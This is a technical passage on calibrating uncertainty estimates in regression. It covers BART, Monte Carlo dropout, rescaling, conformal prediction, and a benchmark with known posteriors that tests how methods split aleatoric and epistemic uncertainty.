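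Letting the noise vary raised coverage by only one point. The remaining shortfall may come from the new kinds of molecule, since BART's posterior variance stops growing at the edge of the training data. High coverage alone is easy to obtain. Two of the random forest methods reached 97% and 98%, but generally with wider intervals, while a third, based on quantiles, reached only 77%.

Feng and colleagues also simulated activities from the fitted model and compared them with the training data. On a rat dataset, every simulated set had a higher maximum than the real one, so the model predicted extreme activities that did not occur. On another dataset, the real maximum was in the middle of the simulated maxima. This check needs no new data and can expose a poor noise model before anyone relies on its intervals.

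The BART experiments evaluated the intervals by coverage and median width. Neither measure shows whether the molecules with the widest intervals had the largest errors. Both also use the predictive variance, which includes noise, so they can miss a posterior variance that is much too small. The results are therefore good evidence about BART's total variance but weak evidence about its epistemic part.

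### Multiplying by a constant

If a variance ranks cases well but has the wrong size, the simplest repair is to multiply it by a constant. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) did this for dropout networks that also predict the noise variance, in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*. They found that the predictive variance was systematically too small on several medical problems, and that a single factor corrected its size without changing the predictions.

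The factor comes from a calibration set, a group of cases that the model did not train on. Let v be the stated variance for a case and e its error. If we multiply every variance by a factor a, the average log-likelihood under normal errors is

average of −½[log(2πav) + e²/(av)]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = average of e²/v

The Small variances in the four-house example were all ten times too small, so the factor is 10 and rescaling repairs them perfectly. The Shuffled variances had the right average but were unrelated to the errors, and their factor is (1/3 + 2 + 3/4 + 2)/4 ≈ 1.27. Rescaling by this factor raises the coverage of the 95% intervals from 91% to 94%, close to the target, but the correlation between the variances and the errors is still zero, because multiplying by a positive constant never changes the order of the cases.

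The constant also means something different if the variance has no noise term. Suppose the posterior variances at two inputs are correct, at 0.1 and 0.3, and the noise variance is 1. The average squared errors on observed outcomes are then 1.1 and 1.3. The formula gives a factor of (11 + 4.33)/2 ≈ 7.7, which changes the variances to 0.77 and 2.3. The first is now too small as a predictive variance and the second too large, and both are far too large as epistemic uncertainty. If the noise is constant, the correct repair is to add its variance. In the previous section's plot of squared error against posterior variance, the intercept is the noise variance and the slope is the scale. Here both are 1, so the posterior variances need no rescaling.

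A rescaling factor estimated from familiar cases may also fail on unfamiliar ones. In the Californian data, dropout's predictive variance on the random test set was 0.024 and its average squared error was 0.010, so rescaling would multiply the variance by roughly 0.4. On the test set with extreme cases, the same factor would lower the variance from 0.226 to about 0.09, while the average squared error was 0.29. The variance there would go from about 20% too small to about a third of the average squared error. The ensemble would need a factor close to 0.9 on the random test set and about 0.08 on the test set with extreme cases.

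Using a different factor for each group of cases can improve the ranking as well as the scale. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier project on the same radiotherapy data that gave each organ and target region its own factor, the standard deviation of the ratio of error to uncertainty in that region. These factors can change the order of points from different regions, but not of points within a region. Tan and colleagues decided against them for their own method because they saw no theoretical justification for them. The usefulness of separate factors depends on whether the pattern of errors in the calibration patients recurs in new ones, which one can check on a further set of patients.

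### Switching dropout on after training

Rescaling is essential if the network was trained without dropout. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks*, take a trained network and switch dropout on only for prediction, which gives a variance without retraining. They compared this method with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on regression datasets and on counting people in images of crowds, and concluded that it can be competitive, but only with a suitable scale factor.

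The factor is needed because, in the earlier formula for dropout in the last hidden layer, the variance is proportional to (1 − p)/p. This multiplier is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, so the analyst can make the variance nine times larger by changing only the dropout rate. In this simple case, the rescaled variance is the same for every rate. Tsymbalov and colleagues found a similar effect in deeper networks, where changing the dropout probability mostly multiplied all the standard deviations by a common factor.

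Ledda and colleagues found that the scaling factor with the best log-likelihood does not always have the lowest calibration error, so the best factor depends on the goal. Rescaling also can't add information that the spread of the dropout passes lacks. A network trained without dropout was not trained to keep its outputs stable when units are missing, so unstable outputs are a less direct sign that an input is unfamiliar.

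### Conformal prediction with BART or dropout draws

Conformal prediction replaces the scale factor with a rule that guarantees coverage. The simplest version sorts the absolute errors on a calibration set and uses one of the largest as the half-width of every interval. With 199 calibration cases and a target of 95%, this is the 190th smallest error. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 190 smallest. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or the model is poor.

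The guarantee is only for marginal coverage, the average over all houses. Because every interval has the same width, coverage may be lower for houses that are hard to predict than for easy ones. Dividing each error by the model's stated standard deviation before sorting makes the widths proportional to that standard deviation. But like multiplying the standard deviations by a constant, this still relies on the model's ranking of which houses are more uncertain.

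EPICSCORE, a method from Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, goes further by fitting a second model to the errors, which can be BART, a dropout network or a Gaussian process. With absolute errors, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train any model to predict the outcome.
2. Compute its errors on one part of the held-out data, and fit BART or a dropout network to predict the distribution of the error at each input.
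3. Average this distribution over the BART draws or dropout passes, so that disagreement between them widens it.
4. On the rest of the held-out data, convert each error to its percentile in the predicted distribution for that input, and find the percentile that gives the required coverage.
5. For a new case, use the error at that percentile of its own predicted distribution as the half-width of the interval.

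The third step brings in the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that at a well-sampled input, all the draws give normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, while at a sparsely sampled input, the draws are split equally among standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average standard deviation is the same, but the 95th percentile of the absolute error is 1.96 at the first input and 2.29 at the second, because the draws with a standard deviation of 1.5 make large errors more likely. If the fourth step shows that the predicted distributions are so narrow that 95% coverage requires the 98th percentile, the half-widths become 2.33 at the first input and 2.87 at the second.

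Cabezas and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least the target for a calibration set of any size, and that under further conditions the coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow. In their experiments, the intervals widened where data were scarce and stayed narrow where they were plentiful, and the method performed well compared with existing conformal methods.

Unlike rescaling by a constant, this procedure can change how cases rank by uncertainty, because the second model learns where the first makes large errors. It can learn this only from errors in the held-out data, and there are none between clusters or beyond the largest house. The interval widths there depend on how the draws behave. BART's draws spread no further beyond the edge of the data than at it, and the spread of a dropout network's draws may barely change across a gap. The guarantee of average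 coverage still holds, because few cases from the same distribution fall in these regions.

The guarantee no longer applies if the new cases come from a different distribution, as Merck's later molecules probably did. Zhan and colleagues included ordinary conformal prediction among their six methods. Its coverage was close to the target on the building and robot-arm data but fell substantially on the concrete and yacht data as the training sets grew, possibly because the fixed test set differed from the training and calibration cases. Such a difference would break the assumption behind the guarantee.

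## When is label noise counted as model uncertainty, and model error as noise?

Rescaling and conformal prediction correct the total width of an interval, but not how the variance is divided between noise and uncertainty about the function. A model can get the total right while assigning much of it to the wrong part. Someone who uses the division to decide whether to collect more data would then make the wrong choice, even if the model is well calibrated.

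### Noisier labels make the function harder to learn

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be connected to some extent, because noise should raise both. For example, the average of 20 sale prices is a less certain estimate of the true average when the prices vary more.

Suppose that f is constant within a region containing 20 observations, and that its prior variance there is 1. The formula for a BART leaf then gives

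posterior variance = 1/(20/σ² + 1)

Ordinary BART assumes one noise variance for all inputs. If a quiet region and a noisy region each have 20 observations, its estimate will be near the average of their two variances, 2.125.

| | Quiet region | Noisy region |
|---|---|---|
| True noise variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Correct posterior variance | 0.012 | 0.167 |
| Posterior variance with pooled noise | 0.096 | 0.096 |
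| Average squared error of the pooled model's estimate | 0.019 | 0.173 |

In the quiet region, the pooled model's posterior variance is eight times the correct one, because noise from the other region counts as uncertainty about the function. In the noisy region, the variance is more than 40% too small. The 95% credible intervals almost always contain the true value in the quiet region, but only 86% of the time in the noisy one.

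In the last row, the true values are assumed to follow the prior, and the average is 0.096, which equals the model's predicted variance. A calibration test would therefore detect no problem unless it grouped the cases by input.

The mistake also affects the choice of where to collect new data. A 21st observation would lower the correct posterior variance by 0.0067 in the noisy region and by 0.0006 in the quiet one. The pooled model predicts a reduction of 0.004 in both, so it gives no reason to sample one region over the other.

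A model with a separate noise variance for each region would avoid these errors, but it would have to estimate those variances. With 20 observations, an estimated variance has a standard error of about a third of its value. The posterior variance in the quiet region is nearly proportional to the noise variance, so most of that error carries over to it.

In this example, the noisy region also has the higher correct posterior variance. If it had 1,000 observations instead of 20, its posterior variance would be 0.004, lower than in the quiet region. The correct correlation between the two uncertainties therefore depends on where the data are, and can range from strongly positive to strongly negative.

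In regression, the correct epistemic variance depends on label noise. The two regions above have equally many observations, but the noisier one has a much larger posterior variance. A positive correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates therefore indicates conflation only if it is higher than the correct correlation, and checking this requires knowing the true noise and the true posterior. Researchers nevertheless often judge a method by how weakly its two estimates correlate. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals measured with light, accepts some correlation because noisy cases tend to be rarer in the training data, but says it should be low. In its classification tests, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) treats an epistemic estimate that does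 not respond to label noise at all as the ideal, which would be wrong for regression.

### Signal or noise

If a model allows the noise to vary with the input, it can fit scattered outcomes in one region either as noise or as a change in the function. Bleich and Kapelner kept their variance model simple because of this ambiguity.

The likelihood shows how much evidence this decision needs. Suppose again that f has a peak, that a smooth curve passes 0.4 below it, and that the noise variance is 0.5. A model can explain the outcomes under the peak with a peaked mean and a noise variance of 0.5, or with a smooth mean and a noise variance of 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. On average, each observation favours the peaked mean by a log-likelihood of

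½ log(0.66/0.5) ≈ 0.139

Ten observations multiply the odds of the correct explanation over the other by about 4, and 50 multiply them by about 1,000. If the prior gives the smooth mean 20 times the weight of the peaked one, the model will attribute the error to noise with 10 observations but not with 50. In heteroscedastic BART, the setting k partly determines this prior weighting.

The evidence accumulates much faster where noise is low. With a noise variance of 0.01, each observation favours the peaked mean by ½ log(0.17/0.01) ≈ 1.42, and three observations make it about 70 times as probable. Yet even there, neural networks can count error as noise, because the way they are trained makes this hard to correct.

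A network with a noise output weights each squared error by one over the predicted noise variance. Early in training, the network has not yet fit the peak, so its predictions there are 0.4 too low. The predicted variance for those cases rises from 0.01 towards 0.17, and their weight falls from 100 towards about 6. Errors under the peak then count much less in training than errors elsewhere, so the early mistake can last.

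Conversely, a very flexible mean can fit label noise as if it were part of the function, which makes the residuals smaller than the noise. If a leaf's value is the average of its n observations, the average squared residual is (n − 1)/n of the noise variance, or 95% with 20 observations and 50% with two. A network that reproduces every training outcome has residuals of zero, so a noise estimate based on them would also be near zero.

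### Error in the noise output

Jiménez and colleagues give the size of the absorbed error for a network with a noise output. For a given prediction m(x), the expected value of the noise output is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

This is the expected squared error from the first section, so a well-trained noise output estimates the whole error at x, not only the noise. For the house in the worked example, the output would be 0.66.

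| | Noise | Function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual expected squared error | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Model with the correct noise variance | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Model whose noise output absorbs the error | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Absorbing model error into the noise variance makes the total variance more accurate, at 6% too high instead of 18% too low. Coverage and log-likelihood depend only on the total, so they would favour the model with the wrong noise variance. But that model's split between noise and model uncertainty is less accurate. It puts the reducible share of the error at 6%, when a better model could remove 24%.

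The formula applies to new outcomes, which had no influence on the prediction. An overfitted network's residuals on its training cases are smaller than the noise, so its noise estimate can also be too low.

Jiménez and colleagues review several remedies. In one, the network learns the mean for a while before it starts to learn the variance. Another changes the loss to restrict how the mean learns, and a third splits training into two parts and modifies data points in the second. They point out that none of these changes the formula, so the noise output still includes whatever error remains in the mean. The remedies can still help, because a better mean leaves less error in the noise output. They do not remove bias that remains after training, such as bias from a penalty on large weights.

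A noise output that absorbs error may predict errors better than the epistemic estimate. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026) tested a network that estimates the relative poses of robots in a formation from camera images. In simulation, the rank correlations with actual error for the network's two outputs were 0.68 and 0.66 for the learned noise variance, and 0.22 and 0.60 for the dropout variance. On real images the gap was smaller, with 0.47 and 0.39 for the noise variance and 0.36 and 0.37 for the dropout variance. The paper's explanation is that the dropout masks do not depend on the data, so the dropout variance plausibly measures the network's sensitivity to its parameters instead of its error. Another likely reason is that the noise output learned directly from squared errors, so it could pick up any predictable part of the network's own error, while training never compared the dropout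 variance with an error.

### A simulation with known noise and known bias

Jiménez and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated problem with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise of variance x⁴

The function is hard to learn between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where it goes through more than seven full cycles, and easy to learn after that, where it declines smoothly. The noise is low on the left and high on the right, with a variance of 0.0016 at x = 0.2 and 0.41 at x = 0.8. A method that separates the two uncertainties should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

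To find out how much predictions really vary, they drew 20 datasets from this process and trained 10 networks on each, with different random starting weights. The variance of the 200 predictions at an input combines data uncertainty, the variation from having a different dataset, and procedural uncertainty, the variation between networks trained on the same dataset. Neither includes the bias.

They then applied eight methods to training sets of 50, 100 and 500 cases, with five random repetitions for each method. The dropout network had four hidden layers of 100 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and a noise output. The table compares it with an ensemble and with the 200 reference networks, averaged over the test inputs. The last column gives the distance between the estimated and true standard deviations of the noise.

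| Training cases | Method | Model variance | Average deviation from f | Distance from true noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| 100 | Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.235 |
| 100 | Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.248 |
| 500 | Dropout | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| 500 | Ensemble | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| 500 | Reference | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.076 |

With 100 cases, the dropout network's predictions deviated from the true function by 0.190 on average. The average squared deviation was therefore at least 0.190² ≈ 0.036, four times the dropout variance. With 500 cases, it was at least 1.8 times the dropout variance. Across methods, the bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate and mostly uncorrelated with it.

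The missing error appeared in the noise estimates. On the left, where there is almost no noise, the networks estimated substantial noise because they had not learned the oscillations. When Jiménez and colleagues grouped the inputs by bias, the estimated noise was much further from the truth where the bias was high. More data brought the noise estimates closer to the truth on average but did not solve the problem on the left, where the epistemic estimate shrank while the predictions stayed wrong.

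Epistemic estimates also missed part of the variance. An ensemble trains every member on the same dataset, so its spread measures only procedural uncertainty. Dropout trains a single network, and its masks don't vary the dataset or the starting weights. The dropout variance hardly changed between 100 and 500 cases, while the reference variance fell by two thirds. However, the reference networks were trained without dropout. Dropout restricts a network, which probably lowers its variance across datasets and raises its bias, so the reference variance may overstate how much a dropout network's predictions would vary.

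The failures were milder on real data. Jiménez and colleagues used 1.2 million New York taxi trips to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. They divided the trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each, which approximates drawing new datasets. The variance across these 500 networks was 0.0129, compared with 0.0106 for dropout and 0.0083 for the ensemble. Dropout came closer to the reference, although its masks resemble neither a new dataset nor a new training run.

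The reference for each method's noise estimate was the average noise output of five networks trained on all the trips, about 0.122. The dropout network, trained on 1% of the trips, gave 0.128. The excess of 0.0066 is only 5% of the noise but more than half of the dropout variance. If the excess is model error counted as noise, the epistemic uncertainty is considerably larger than the dropout variance. The reference is also a noise output, though, so it may include some model error too. Any bias that remains after training on 1.2 million trips would count as noise in both estimates.

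Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This is not a safe general rule for dropout, because its variance can also be too large, as it was in the one-weight network and on the random test set of Californian houses.

### Can random masks measure label noise?

One could also apply dropout only to the output heads, the last layers of a network, which turn its internal features into a prediction and a noise variance. The spread across their dropout masks would still be epistemic, even though these layers are closest to the outcome, because it comes from changing which units are dropped and not from noise in the labels.

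In the earlier formula for dropout before a linear output, the variance depends only on the dropout rate and the units' contributions to the prediction, not on the scatter of sale prices. Two networks with the same dropout rate and weights would have the same dropout variance, even if one was trained on prices with a noise variance of 0.01 and the other on prices with a noise variance of 10.

A variance that measures label noise should quadruple when the noise standard deviation doubles, and it should not depend on the analyst's choice of dropout rate. The dropout variance does not scale this way, and it does depend on the dropout rate, as it did in Verdoja and Kyrki's experiment with 500 units. Noise can affect the dropout variance by changing the weights of a network that overfits, but this effect has no fixed relation to the amount of noise.

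Dropout masks in the noise head change the predicted noise variance from pass to pass. In the earlier table of five passes, the noise variances average 0.50, which is the estimate of the label noise, and their own variance is 0.008. If that 0.008 measures any uncertainty, it is uncertainty about the noise level, which is epistemic because more data would reduce it.

### A benchmark with known posteriors

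A simulation with one true function can measure bias, but not how uncertain a learner should be given the data. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which both quantities are known.

They draw the true function from a chosen prior, add noise of known variance, and give the method being tested only the resulting data. They then compute the posterior under the same prior and the same noise variances. This reference posterior is correct by construction, since the true function really did come from that prior. For squared error, they define the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction m(x) as

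variance of the reference posterior + (m(x) − mean of the reference posterior)²

Wizgall and colleagues call the second term the deployment gap. It is the penalty for predicting something other than the best guess that the data allow. Suppose that the reference posterior for the house has mean 2.9 and variance 0.05, and that the model predicts 2.6. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.05 + (2.9 − 2.6)² = 0.14. The posterior variance alone would not reflect the poor prediction. The squared error against the true value of 3.0 is 0.16, but it would be zero if the model happened to predict 3.0, even with no data nearby. Wizgall and colleagues argue that a learner who can't know that the guess was lucky should still count as uncertain.

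They took the inputs from 13 real datasets, on subjects including concrete strength, diamonds and white wine, and discarded the real outcomes. They generated new ones in every combination of the following conditions:

- three priors for the function: Gaussian processes, heteroscedastic BART and small Bayesian neural networks
- four noise patterns: constant noise, a steady increase in one direction, two separate noisy regions, and a sudden jump
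- two ways of choosing the training inputs: evenly across the input space, or with none from the outermost fifth

This gives 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The training sets had 336 to 4,771 cases, and the noise variance was 20% to 50% of the function's variance.

BART supplies one of the reference posteriors but is not among the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues scored. They ran its sampler much more thoroughly than analysts usually do, using 250 chains with 5,000 warm-up iterations each and lowering the temperature in stages from 3 to 1 over the first 75% of the warm-up. The resulting 90% credible intervals contained the true function 90.2% of the time. On two of the largest datasets, a warm-up four times as long changed the posterior standard deviation by at most about 5%.

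BART's posterior can therefore have the right coverage if the prior matches the function, the sampler explores enough and the noise is known. Here the sampler received the true noise variance at every training input, so it never had to separate signal from noise. The results therefore don't show how well heteroscedastic BART divides the variance when it must estimate both signal and noise. Tree-based methods also did better when the truth came from the BART prior, with an average rank of 9.0 out of 17 compared with 12.8 under the other priors, so testing BART only on its own prior would overstate its performance.

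### How well the estimates ranked the inputs

The scored methods included linear regression, several Gaussian processes, boosted trees and neural networks. The dropout network used 128 passes, a noise output and a dropout rate between 0.05 and 0.35. Wizgall and colleagues chose the rate and other settings by the log-likelihood of the total variance on validation data, and they note that this procedure does not reward a correct split of that variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They calculate that with only 10 passes, random variation alone would limit the rank correlation of a variance estimate to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128 passes.

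Across the methods, the average rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, so noise was generally easier to rank. The best two methods on both were a Gaussian process with a learned noise function and a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. The worst two were an evidential network and a network that predicts its own error. Dropout was in neither pair.

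The network that predicts its own error follows the method of Lahlou and colleagues and counts model error as noise by design. It sets the noise variance to the average squared error on held-out cases, which includes all model error, and subtracts this from the error predicted at each input. The difference is negative wherever the predicted error is below that average, so Wizgall and colleagues had to shift all the values upwards. The shift preserves the ranking but leaves the sizes without a clear meaning.

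For every method, the epistemic estimate agreed better with the variance of the reference posterior than with the epistemic uncertainty that includes the deployment gap. This is expected, since the spread of a model's own predictions does not include bias. Agreement with the squared error against the true function was weak throughout, partly because single squared errors are noisy.

All these correlations measure ranking, not calibration.

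### How strongly the two estimates should correlate

In the benchmark, the rank correlation between the reference posterior variance and the noise variance averaged 0.42, which is the correct correlation between the two uncertainties. Noisier regions tended to be harder to learn, as in the two-region example, but differences in the amount of nearby data weakened the link.

The table shows the correlation between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The last two columns show that correlation minus the correct one. In one column, epistemic uncertainty is the posterior variance alone, and in the other it also includes the deployment gap.

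| Method | Correlation of its two estimates | Excess over truth, posterior variance | Excess over truth, with deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Bagged networks | 0.35 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Gaussian process with learned noise | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

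Most of the 0.50 correlation between dropout's estimates is therefore correct if the target is the posterior variance, because it comes from the data rather than the method. If the target also includes the deployment gap, the correct correlation for dropout is only 0.26, because a model's bias is less closely tied to the noise. Dropout's estimates are then correlated about twice as strongly as they should be.

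The excess also depended on the training inputs. Relative to the posterior variance, it was 0.03 when the inputs covered the whole space and 0.12 when the outermost fifth was empty. In the empty region, the correct epistemic uncertainty rises whether the noise is high or low. The larger excess there may mean that the dropout variance does not rise enough, which would fit the flat intervals in the gaps described earlier.

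The correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't by itself show how good the method is. The Gaussian process with learned noise had a strong correlation, almost the same as dropout's, yet it was one of the two best methods at ranking both uncertainties. The ensemble's estimates were less correlated than the true quantities, so it missed some of the real link between them.

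Evidential learning is the clearest case of noise counted as model uncertainty. Its epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by a learned number ν, so an input with more noise gets more epistemic uncertainty unless ν compensates. The data also constrain ν only weakly. If the total variance is 0.6, then ν = 5 gives 0.5 aleatoric and 0.1 epistemic, while ν = 1 gives 0.3 for each. With the other parameters adjusted to match, both settings predict the same distribution for the outcome, so they have the same likelihood. For the boosted trees, ν had so little effect on the order of the inputs that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked them identically.

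The form of a network's outputs can also link the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Some networks output the mean and variance of the outcome directly. Others output natural parameters, from which the mean is calculated by multiplying the variance v by another output. Suppose the members of an ensemble agree on v, and the other output has a variance of 0.01 across members. The variance of their means, which is the epistemic estimate, is then 0.01v², or 0.01 where v = 1 and 0.16 where v = 4. The epistemic estimate therefore rises with the noise estimate solely because of the multiplication. With natural parameters, the correlation between the two estimates rose from 0.36 to 0.53 for ensembles and from 0.35 to 0.55 for bagged networks, but barely changed for dropout, from 0.50 to 0.48. Wizgall and colleagues offer the multiplication only as a possible explanation, since it does not account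 for the results of all the methods.

They also tested how useful the split is for unfamiliar cases. They trained the methods on white wines, gave them red wines and held-out white ones, and measured how often a red wine received a larger epistemic uncertainty than a white one. Chance gives 50%. Dropout scored 94%, but each wine's distance from the training data scored 98%. Among red and white wines at similar distances, dropout fell to 53%, although the true posterior variance of the red wines was still 1.36 times as high. Ensembles scored 67%. Adding the noise estimate to the epistemic one made most of the neural networks worse at the original task. The most accurate network fell from 98% to 74%, because noisy white wines then had total uncertainties as high as those of red ones.
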